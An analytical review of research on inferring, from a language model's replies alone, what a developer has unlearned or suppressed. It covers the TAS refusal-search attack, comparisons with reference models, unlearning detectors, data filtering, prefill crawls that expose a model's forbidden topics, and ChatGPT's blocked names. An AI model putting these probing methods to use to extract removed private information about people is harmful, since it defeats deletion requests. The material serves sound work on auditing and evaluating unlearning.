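A user of a commercial chatbot sees only its replies and cannot compute losses or gradients. In a September 2026 preprint, Au and colleagues show that the replies can be enough to identify the forgotten material if the model refuses questions about it. Their attack, Targeted Active Search (TAS), looks for a name that draws unusual refusals and then works out which questions about that person the developer removed.

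### Names, templates and refusals

The investigator starts with retained questions, which the developer did not remove. TAS extracts the names from these questions and replaces each name with a blank, producing templates such as "Where was ___ born?" It can then put any of the names into any of the templates. PISTOL's questions are about contracts between two parties, so its templates have two blanks, and swapping the names makes a different question.

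| | DUSK | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the dataset | 827 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Names | 71 | 24 | 223 |
| Candidates | 71 names | 552 ordered pairs | 223 names |
| Distinct templates | 18 | 34 | 3,606 |
| Query budget | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

TOFU has so many templates because its questions ask for the same facts in different words. Au and colleagues had Llama-3-8B rewrite them as 74 standard templates, then kept the 30 that call for a short factual answer, such as questions beginning with "who", "where" or "when". A model usually responds to such a question by naming a fact or declining, so refusals are easier to recognise.

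TAS gives each reply a refusal score from 0 to 1, which is the higher of two measures. The first is 1 if the reply matches any of a long list of patterns, including "I cannot", "I don't know" and "I'm drawing a blank". A reply that only says something is absent, such as information about an author's pseudonyms, doesn't count unless the model also declines in the first person. The second measure compares the reply's meaning with that of 21 sample refusals, to catch wordings that the patterns miss. TAS treats a score of at least 0.5 as a refusal.

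### Choosing the next question

TAS records its suspicion of each name as a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Every name starts at Beta(1,1), with a mean of 0.5. A refusal adds 4 to $\alpha$ and an answer adds 1 to $\beta$, so after one query the mean is

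$$\frac{1+4}{(1+4)+1} \approx 0.83 \ \text{ after a refusal}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+(1+1)} \approx 0.33 \ \text{ after an answer}$$

Au and colleagues give refusals more weight than answers because they expect the model to refuse nearly always for a removed name and rarely for other names. But under those assumptions an answer is strong evidence too. If the removed name drew refusals 90% of the time and other names 5%, a refusal would multiply the odds that a name was the removed one by 18, and an answer would divide them by 9.5. The extra weight makes more sense if the removed name draws refusals only half the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds by 10 and an answer divides them by only 1.9, so on a logarithmic scale a refusal counts about 3.6 times as much. That lower refusal rate is plausible here because the developer removed only some of the questions about the person.

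With this weighting, a name that draws a refusal one time in five has a mean near 0.5, so the mean is not the probability that the developer removed the name.

Each template also has its own Beta distribution, but a refusal shifts it down instead of up, because a question that the model refuses for everybody doesn't help to single anyone out.

When a query names two companies, a refusal doesn't show which one caused it, so TAS divides the credit between them in proportion to their current means. If the means are 0.8 and 0.4, the first company gets about 2.7 of the 4 points and the second gets about 1.3. If the model answers the query, the answer counts fully against both companies.

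TAS uses up to 20% of its query budget on a warm-up that spreads queries across the candidates. On TOFU, the warm-up is 1,000 queries, or four to five per name. At least 70% of the budget then goes to Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing promising options against untested ones. At each step, TAS draws a random number from every distribution, then queries the model using the name and the template that each had the highest draw. On PISTOL, it can query the two companies in both orders.

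Suppose that during the warm-up the model answers all four prompts about one name, but answers three and refuses one about another. The first name then has a Beta(1,5) distribution, with a mean of 0.17, and the second has a Beta(5,4) distribution, with a mean of 0.56. TAS will return to the second name much more often, and if the refusal was a fluke, further answers will lower that name's mean.

### Re-testing the leaders

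Thompson sampling tests some names much more than others. The leader might have had thirty queries and the runner-up only two, so their mean refusal scores aren't comparable. TAS uses the last 10% of the budget to ask the same number of questions about each leading candidate, with the same templates, and ranks them again by mean refusal score. On PISTOL, it first fixes the company with the clearer lead and then compares possible partners for it.

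This step matters a lot on PISTOL. When Au and colleagues ranked the pairs by their Beta means alone, accuracy never rose above 0.75, and a larger budget didn't help.

The investigator doesn't know how many people the developer removed, so TAS sorts the re-tested names by refusal score and cuts the list at the largest gap. It then fills every template with each name above the cut and asks the model the resulting questions. The questions that the model clearly refuses form TAS's reconstruction of the forget set.

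### Rival search strategies

Au and colleagues applied DPO, NPO and LUNAR to each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, producing nine unlearned models per dataset. They ran each search with three random seeds. The table shows how often each strategy named exactly the right person or pair.

| Search | DUSK | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1.000 | 0.889 | Ran out of memory |
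| Random | 0.852 | 0.296 | 0.185 |
| Greedy | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.333 |
| UCB | 0.926 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| TAS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The greedy search keeps returning to the candidate with the highest refusal score so far, so a few misleading refusals can keep it on the wrong candidate. UCB (upper confidence bound) ranks candidates by their average score plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried. On PISTOL, UCB queried the right pair in 85.2% of runs and named it in the same percentage, so its errors there probably came from never trying the right pair. TAS has the advantage of scoring companies separately, so a refusal about one contract makes it more likely to test the same company with other partners.

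The random search's result on PISTOL looks like bad luck. A thousand random queries have about an 84% chance of including the right pair, but only a third of the runs included it. This would happen if all nine models shared the same three random sequences and two of those sequences didn't contain the pair.

Its result on TOFU is more puzzling. The search asked roughly 22 questions per name, so counting refusals should nearly always have identified a name that drew far more of them than the rest. Either other names also drew many refusals, or the random search ranked the names poorly. Refusal rates for the other names would show which explanation is right, but Au and colleagues don't report them.

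### Recovering the questions

Recall of the forgotten questions was 0.861 on DUSK, 0.954 on PISTOL and 0.873 on TOFU. Precision was 0.680, 0.658 and 0.576.

Once the investigator has the right name, high recall is easy, because reporting every template with that name in it would recover all the questions that the templates cover. The refusals raise precision by shortening this list. The averages are consistent with forget sets of four questions on DUSK and 17 on PISTOL. If those are the true sizes, reporting every template would give a precision of about 0.22 on DUSK and 0.50 on PISTOL, so the refusals helped much more on DUSK.

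The unlearning methods left different traces. In the next table, answer overlap is the share of words from the original answer that the unlearned model still produced. All figures are averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Answer overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.966 | 0.586 | 0.227 |
| NPO | 0.943 | 0.530 | 0.041 |
| LUNAR | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.124 |

DPO and NPO spread refusals widely, so TAS recovered nearly all the forgotten questions along with many others. LUNAR confined refusals more closely to the forget set, but TAS missed more of that set. On TOFU, TAS's recall for LUNAR was only 0.667 and varied a lot between models.

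Unlearning can hide the answers without hiding which questions were removed. On PISTOL, the NPO models had an answer overlap of 0.000, yet TAS recovered 96.1% of the removed questions. On TOFU, the average overlap after DPO was 0.443, and the spread implies that at least one of the three models still produced more than 80% of the words in the original answers. TAS recovered every removed question from these models. A developer who checks only whether the answers are gone therefore cannot tell whether the model still reveals the target.

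### When the model refuses related questions too

On PISTOL, trying every combination did worse than TAS, even though it should be the safest strategy. Au and colleagues attribute this to collateral refusals, which are refusals of questions the developer did not try to remove. If the developer removed the contract between companies X and Y, the model may also refuse questions about X's contracts with other companies, or about the same two companies in reverse order. Several pairs then have similar refusal scores, and asking more questions doesn't necessarily separate them.

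PISTOL makes such spillover likely because its contracts share parties. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, joined 24 companies and people by 20 contracts. One company had eight contracts and another had seven, including one between the two. Qiu and colleagues compared removing that contract with removing one between the company with eight contracts and a partner with no others. They scored each attempt by its distance from the ideal result, in which the model forgets the target completely and keeps everything else. With gradient difference on Llama-2-7B, the distance was 65.6 for the contract between the two well-connected companies and 29.4 for the other.

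However, the exhaustive search's scores are consistent with an error on only one of the nine models, where it got one company right and ranked the true partner second. The search had asked about every pair with every template, so the error probably came from how it ranked the replies. Applying TAS's final ranking to the exhaustive results might have corrected it.

TAS also works because the models usually make up a date or a price when asked about a contract that does not exist. The network has only 20 contracts, so at most 40 of the 552 ordered pairs correspond to a real one. An honest model would decline to answer about all the others, and the removed pair would be one refusal among hundreds.

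*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) provides a separate measurement of collateral refusals, for a method that trains the model to reply "No idea" to questions about the forgotten material. It put 400 questions on neighbouring topics, each in ten wordings, to the unlearned model, which refused 3.4% of the time and repeated fragments of a refusal another 0.8% of the time. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. Refusals this rare would hardly affect a search that asks 20 questions about each topic. They resemble the knowledge holes that Ko and colleagues found near a forget set, except that here the model declines to answer instead of breaking down.

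### Two removed people

Au and colleagues also removed two people at once, using two pairs from DUSK and two from TOFU. TAS ranked both removed people above everyone else in all 36 runs, but it correctly reported two names in only 26. In the other ten, it reported one name six times and three names four times.

The errors come from cutting the list at the largest gap. Suppose the model refuses 100% and 40% of the re-test questions about the two removed people, and 5% of those about the next name. The largest gap is between the two removed people, so TAS reports only the first. If the removed people instead score 90% and 80%, a third person who was not removed scores 50%, and the rest score 5%, the largest gap comes after the third name and TAS reports all three. The ranking is right in both cases, so the investigator needs a better rule for where to cut the list.

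### How hard the test was

In the main experiments, TAS had to find only one target per dataset: Roland Lancaster on DUSK, one pair of companies on PISTOL and Jaime Vasquez on TOFU. The runs differ in model, unlearning method and random seed, but three targets are too few to show much about whether some people are harder to find. If TAS failed on one target in five, it would still succeed on three random targets about half the time. The experiments with two removed people add six more names, all of which TAS ranked correctly. With the same one-in-five failure rate, TAS would succeed on all nine targets only about 13% of the time, so these experiments make the evidence stronger than the main results alone.

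TAS builds a pool of candidates from the retained questions, and Au and colleagues assume that the target appears in those questions. This contradicts their claim that the investigator has no candidate pool containing the target. They reason that everyone has both public and private information and that a developer will usually remove only the private part. The assumption is reasonable for a celebrity or a hospital patient with many other records. It fails when a developer removes everything about someone, as in entity-level unlearning, unless the investigator gets the name from elsewhere.

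The claim of 99.7% fewer queries also depends on a generous comparison. TAS can stop early when one name has a clear lead, and with this rule it used 2,488 queries on average on TOFU. Au and colleagues compare this with the 804,138 ways of putting 223 names into 3,606 templates, but many of those templates are paraphrases. The 30 templates that TAS kept give only 6,690 combinations. The full budget of 5,000 queries is about 75% of that number, and the average with early stopping is about 37%. An exhaustive search over the same 30 templates would have been practical and a fairer comparison.

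TAS did not always need the shorter list, though. When Au and colleagues gave it the raw templates and the same budget, it still identified Vasquez in every run on both Llama models, using 0.6% of the possible queries. On Gemma-7B, accuracy fell to 0.500, mainly because the LUNAR model's refusals about Vasquez looked like its refusals about anything unfamiliar.

TAS's overall accuracy with raw templates was 0.875, the same as UCB's, so its lead over UCB on TOFU seems to come from rewriting the questions.

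The number of queries needed to search a real model would depend mainly on the number of names. The TOFU experiments allowed about 22 queries per name, so a list of a million people would need about 22 million queries at the same rate. The search needed fewer queries per candidate on PISTOL, where accuracy was close to 1.000 after about 300 queries, less than one per candidate pair. On DUSK, 100 queries were enough for 71 names.

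The recall and precision figures depend on a lenient judge. Llama-3-8B counted a reconstructed question as correct if it concerned the same person and topic as a removed question. For a removed question about whether the details of Vasquez's birth were documented, both "When was Jaime Vasquez born?" and "Where was Jaime Vasquez born?" counted as matches. Of the eight sample reconstructions that Au and colleagues print, six passed, but only two are about essentially the same information as a removed question. They also wrote instructions for a stricter judge but report no results from it. The TOFU figures therefore measure how well TAS finds the topics of the removed questions more than how well it finds the exact facts.

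The most serious omission for an auditor is that Au and colleagues report no control run on a model that had not undergone unlearning. TAS would have returned a name even then, because the largest-gap rule always leaves at least one name above the cut. The early-stopping rule requires a minimum lead, and running it on the original models would show how often a name reaches that lead by chance.

A search for unusual refusals could reveal other subjects that a developer has trained a model to avoid, as Au and colleagues point out, so even a reliable detector of such refusals wouldn't prove unlearning.

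### Why text was enough here

When Mou and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the removed question using only the models' replies, it did little better than chance. The models had unlearned by gradient difference, which doesn't teach a model to refuse, so they still answered fluently. False answers are harder to notice than refusals because the reader has to know the correct answer, such as a person's true birthplace.

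The tests also differed in how much evidence was available. GPT-4 was given one reply to each candidate question, and the developer had removed only one question. TAS could use replies to many questions about each name, and several of the questions about the target were in the forget set. Still, repeated questions would probably not have helped TAS on the models from FUMA, because there would have been no refusals to count.

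Refusals are the expected result of DPO and LUNAR. TAS's success against NPO is harder to explain, because NPO doesn't specify a replacement for the old answer. In the example from Shen and colleagues, an NPO model gave a wrong date for the same contract that was later TAS's target on PISTOL. Au and colleagues may have trained their NPO models differently, or TAS may have counted other strange replies as refusals. Au and colleagues print no NPO replies, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

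### Hiding the refusals

A developer might try to disguise the target by varying the wording of refusals. Au and colleagues doubt that this would work, because TAS detects refusals by meaning as well as wording and combines evidence from many replies. TAS might miss one unusually worded refusal, but the disguise would work only if it missed the refusals to most questions about the removed person.

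The developer could also make the model refuse more questions about related people. Au and colleagues did not test any defences, but they argue that this one would make the model less useful and could still leave a visible boundary between what it refuses and what it answers. They point to PISTOL, where TAS found the right pair despite refusals about its neighbours, but those refusals were a side effect of unlearning. A developer who deliberately made the model refuse questions about twenty other people in the same pattern would be harder to defeat, because re-testing would find no difference between them and the target.

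They suggest "behavioural indistinguishability" as the goal, meaning that an outsider could not tell from the replies whether a question was in the forget set. The LUNAR version of Gemma came closest when TAS used the raw templates, because the model also declined other unfamiliar questions. A model that usually invents answers would have to invent one about the removed person too. This would hide the target from TAS, but it would give users false information about a real person.

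## Comparing the model with other models, and cases from released systems

Searching for refusals works only if the unlearned model refuses. If it gives fluent wrong answers instead, an investigator can compare its scores with those of other developers' models. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a low score on a topic where other models score well could be a sign of unlearning.

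### Predicting a score from other models

The investigator gives the suspect model and several reference models the same questions on a long list of topics. Let $\bar{r}_t$ be the reference models' average score on topic $t$, and let $d$ be the number of points by which the suspect model usually beats that average on other topics. Its expected score is $\bar{r}_t + d$. If it actually scores $s_t$, its shortfall in standard deviations is

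$$z_t = \frac{(\bar{r}_t + d) - s_t}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error of such predictions. To estimate $\sigma$, the investigator can treat each reference model in turn as the suspect and predict its scores from the others. The topics with the highest $z_t$ are the best candidates for removal.

Suppose four reference models average 61 on virology and the suspect model usually scores 2 points above them. We would expect it to score 63, but it scores 35. If the typical error in this prediction is 6 points, the 28-point shortfall is 4.7 standard deviations.

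If prediction errors followed a bell curve with a width of exactly 6 points, chance would produce such a shortfall about once in 650,000 topics. But if the investigator estimated that width from only four models' scores on this one topic, it would happen closer to once in 100 topics, and a list of 1,000 would contain several. Pooling the errors from all topics gives a more reliable estimate of the width. Asking more questions also helps, because with 100 questions per topic, luck alone moves a score of 63 by about 5 points.

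Even a shortfall that is definitely real could have causes other than unlearning. The developer might have trained on fewer scientific papers than its competitors did. It might also have trained mostly on Chinese text, so that the model scores 35 on virology in English and 60 in Chinese. Safety rules can produce the same score, because a model that refuses 44% of the questions and gets 63% of the rest right also scores 35.

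The investigator can check for some of these causes by counting refusals separately from wrong answers and repeating the test in another language. A shortage of scientific papers should also lower the scores on neighbouring subjects such as immunology, but collateral damage from unlearning would lower them too.

### How far models fail together

The comparison works only if models from different developers tend to get the same questions wrong, and to a large extent they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

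*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, which suggests an error in the answer key. An investigator looking at a single model might mistake such failures for gaps left by unlearning, but they lower every model's score equally and so cancel out in a comparison.

Shared errors are less helpful when the reference models are closely related. In the larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Related models' scores predict each other unusually well, so $\sigma$ is too small and an unrelated suspect looks more unusual than it is. Using one model from each family reduces the problem but may not remove it. One model from Google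 and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The reference models may also have the same gap as the suspect. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none has said precisely what it removed or how much. If all four reference models had the same gap in virology, they would also score about 35 and the shortfall would disappear. The comparison can therefore find only what one developer removed and most others kept.

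There is some evidence that a new model family's results can be predicted from those of older families. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends models for a given task. A version trained without any results from modern families came within five percentage points of the full version on measures of how well it ranked the top ten models. However, it could not fully sort models of nearly equal quality, and predicting one model's score on a narrow topic is probably harder than picking good models for a task.

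No published study seems to have tested whether comparing an unlearned model with other models can reveal an unknown target. Researchers use reference models to evaluate unlearning when they already know the target. *Position* (2026) recommends comparing the unlearned model with a model retrained without the forget set, or with the best available approximation of that model. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses an approximation, ICLM-7B, whose training data did not include the Harry Potter books, to judge whether other models have forgotten them. ICLM-7B shows how a model not trained on the books behaves, but an investigator looking for an unknown gap needs models that still have the knowledge.

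### Detectors trained on other model families

Other models can also provide examples of unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, used RMU or NPO to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from four models, then trained classifiers to distinguish the originals from their unlearned copies. An investigator without the suspect model's original could train such a classifier on a different model and apply it to the suspect model.

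The next table shows how well this worked for RMU. Rows show which model supplied the training examples, and columns show which model was tested. The classifiers read the activations of the final layer, which requires white-box access. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 75% | 99% | 99% |
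| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 100% | 49% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues call this strong generalization in their poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. This description fits Zephyr, Qwen and Yi, whose classifiers transferred to one another almost perfectly. But the classifier trained on Llama performed close to chance on every other family, and those trained on other families did worst on Llama. The paper says the three better classifiers reached at least 82% on other models, but two results in its table are about 75%.

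An investigator couldn't tell in advance whether a new suspect model resembles Llama or the other three. The task was also easier than a real investigation, because every model had unlearned the same material by the same method, and half of the test prompts were about that material. The classifiers only distinguished originals from unlearned copies, so it isn't clear how they would label a model fine-tuned for another purpose.

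Detecting that a developer used unlearning does not identify which topic was removed. If the trace were stronger in replies about that topic than in other replies, an investigator might identify it by running the detector on replies about many subjects and seeing where it responds most.

This would not work for NPO, because NPO damaged the models' replies on every subject. Classifiers that read only the models' text were therefore right about 99% of the time on WMDP questions, general exam questions and ordinary chat prompts. One NPO model answered an exam question about public health with a string of unused tokens.

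RMU left a trace in a narrower range of replies. The next table gives the accuracy of text classifiers on RMU models, this time with each classifier trained and tested on the same model. Some classifiers were trained on replies to both WMDP and exam questions, and others on replies to exam questions alone.

| Model | Trained on both: WMDP | Trained on both: exam | Trained on exam only: WMDP | Trained on exam only: exam |
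|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 91% | 54% | 50% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 69% | 99% |

When the classifiers were trained on both kinds of reply, the trace was stronger on the removed topic than on the exam in every model except Yi. But an investigator looking for an unknown target would not have examples about that topic to train on. Classifiers trained on exam replies alone are closer to the investigator's position, and they were less accurate on the removed topic than on the exam in all four models, by 30 percentage points for Yi. An investigator who searched for the subject with the clearest trace would therefore have moved away from the removed topic.

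Chen and colleagues also tried to tell whether a given prompt concerned the removed material. They described each reply by features such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, and took the features' typical values from the NPO version of Zephyr. On an equal mix of relevant and irrelevant prompts, accuracy was above 70% for every unlearned model. This comes closer to identifying the removed topic, but one feature measures divergence from the original model, which the investigator does not have.

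### Models whose makers announced the removal

Some developers have released unlearned models for anyone to download and said what they removed. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made a version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books, so the cause of the gap in its knowledge is certain. To check the result, they wrote 300 prompts about Harry Potter's world with help from GPT-4, and read the completions themselves because GPT-4's judgments were unreliable.

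Later tests of the model also started from the known target. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about Harry Potter, then scored each one under the original and unlearned models by its least likely tokens. For 103 questions, the two scores differed by less than 15%, suggesting that unlearning had barely affected them. The unlearned model still answered some of these correctly, which is content leakage. Finding it required both the original model and the name of the series.

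*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) also looked for side effects by having a judge rate the model's familiarity with other themes. An investigator who doesn't know the target could use the same procedure to rate the model's familiarity with a few hundred popular book series, then compare the ratings with those of other models. Harry Potter should be easy to detect this way because the books are so widely known. The tester would need to be unaware of which model is being tested, since its published name reveals the target.

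Li and colleagues released a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU, another case where the makers confirmed the unlearning. Ko and colleagues came closest to a blind search of this model when they looked for knowledge holes. Their search led back to viruses, but it was only partly blind because it started in part from the forget set.

### Models trained on filtered data

A comparison with reference models should flag a model trained on filtered data as readily as an unlearned one, so testing it on filtered models shows how often it would wrongly suggest unlearning. Some developers announce that they filtered their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein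 model, left out a large set of viral proteins. An investigator who compared either model with unfiltered ones would probably find the gap quickly, but without the developer's statement might attribute it to unlearning.

The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are the most useful for measuring a gap, because O'Brien and colleagues also trained an unfiltered model with the same architecture on the same number of tokens. The next table gives these models' accuracy on WMDP's four-option biology questions. Three larger models could answer about a third of the questions from the options alone, and the table shows results for those questions separately.

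| Model | All questions | Answerable from the options alone | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered models still scored about 40% overall, while guessing gives 25%. A model could reach that score without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. An investigator should therefore exclude questions that a model can answer by such shortcuts.

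On the remaining questions, the gap is surprisingly small. In a separate run of the same test, the weakly filtered model scored 33.9% and its twin 43.6%. It was 1 point behind its twin on a general exam, so its expected score is about 42.6% and its shortfall about 8.7 points. With the typical error of 6 points from the earlier example, that is only 1.5 standard deviations. About 70 topics in a list of 1,000 would fall that far short by chance, so the investigator would miss the removal of nearly a tenth of the pretraining documents.

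The gap is small because these models' expected score on virology is only 43 and guessing gives 25, so lost knowledge can lower the score by at most about 18 points. A stronger model's score can drop further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models.

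Filtering might also have left the models with less practice at multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the weakly filtered model and its twin on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the biology. Both models' scores rose by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed the same. An investigator with the weights could run the same check on any suspect model.

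Another of their experiments suggests a way to distinguish filtering from suppression after training. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models learned no more about the subject, but the models treated with circuit breaking quickly regained the lost knowledge. An investigator who suspects no particular topic could test every topic before and after such fine-tuning and look for one whose score jumps. Each topic would serve as its own control, so rarity and difficulty would matter much less. Nobody seems to have used this method to search for an unknown target. A jump would not prove unlearning, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusal training.

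Fine-tuning on the suspected topic gives a clearer contrast, at least for RMU. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a small model that had unlearned biology through RMU returned to the baseline loss on biology text within 50 steps.

Newer methods combine filtering with suppression. *DETER* (2026) describes one that filters the training documents and also actively suppresses the topic during initial training. The topic is then harder to teach by fine-tuning than it is after filtering alone or RMU. Slower relearning than in a filtered model could therefore be a sign of active suppression, but the investigator would need a comparable filtered model to check this.

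### Topics that released models refuse

Refusals are easier to find than missing knowledge, and researchers have searched for them in released models without a list of candidate topics. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) begin the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and the model continues with a list. The method then discards duplicates, has the model write six requests about each new term, and counts a term as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time. Each forbidden term is then used to start another list.

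The method was first tested on Tulu-3-8B, whose makers published the data that taught it to refuse. Refusal training is therefore known to be the cause, and the results can be checked against a list of 36 topics. Within 1,000 prompts, the method found 30 of them according to the detailed results, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28.

The difference was greater for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B with further training in reasoning. The crawl found refusals that direct questions did not reveal, on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party such as Taiwan, protests and censorship. Llama-3.3-70B did not refuse these subjects. Because the two models share their early training, the refusals must have come from something done later. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between models from unrelated developers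 could provide.

Refusal training is the likely cause, because the model still had the knowledge. When Rager and colleagues started its reasoning with "I know that", it described the Tiananmen Square protests in detail. They also found that the model skipped its usual reasoning in 96% of refusals, and sometimes before long answers that repeated official Chinese positions. But they acknowledge that the method cannot determine why a model refuses, because a refusal may be an accidental by-product of training on something else.

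A third model shows that compression can distort a comparison. Perplexity, a search company, had retrained DeepSeek's model to remove the censorship. An 8-bit version of the retrained model, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the full-precision version refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the 8-bit version to customers. An investigator who compares the suspect with a compressed copy of a reference model may therefore find differences that compression caused.

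The crawl needs no candidate pool because the model generates the candidates. That would remove one of the main obstacles to finding an unlearned person, but Rager and colleagues did not test the crawl on unlearned models, and it may not work on them. Tulu's training teaches it that certain kinds of request are off limits, so asking about forbidden topics can reveal them, but training a model to answer "I don't know" about one person does not teach it that the person is forbidden. The crawl also requires an interface that lets the user begin the model's reply, which Rager and colleagues say most popular services do not offer.

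### Names that ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that it displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Willison (2024) listed five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

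The cause was almost certainly an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's text before the user sees it. Willison noted that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the interface programmers use to access its models. A gap in the model's knowledge should have appeared there too. A news report in the AI Incident Database also attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter.

A user's experiment in the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* fits this explanation. Another user had suggested that the block targeted a terrorist who used the name as an alias. ChatGPT discussed that man, Akhmed Chatayev, and repeatedly used his real name. It broke off only when asked for his aliases. The filter was therefore matching a string of letters, and the model still contained information about him.

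The filter did not change the model, so the case provides no evidence about the traces that unlearning leaves. It does show that hiding information about particular people can draw attention to them. Anyone who typed the blocked names could see that OpenAI had singled them out, and the press soon began looking for the reasons. Hood, an Australian mayor, had complained in 2023 about false statements that ChatGPT made about him, and according to Willison, many of the other names belonged to people who had also complained of defamation. Scorza said that he had asked for his data to be deleted under European privacy law, although ZME Science called the link between such requests and the blocked names "far from confirmed".
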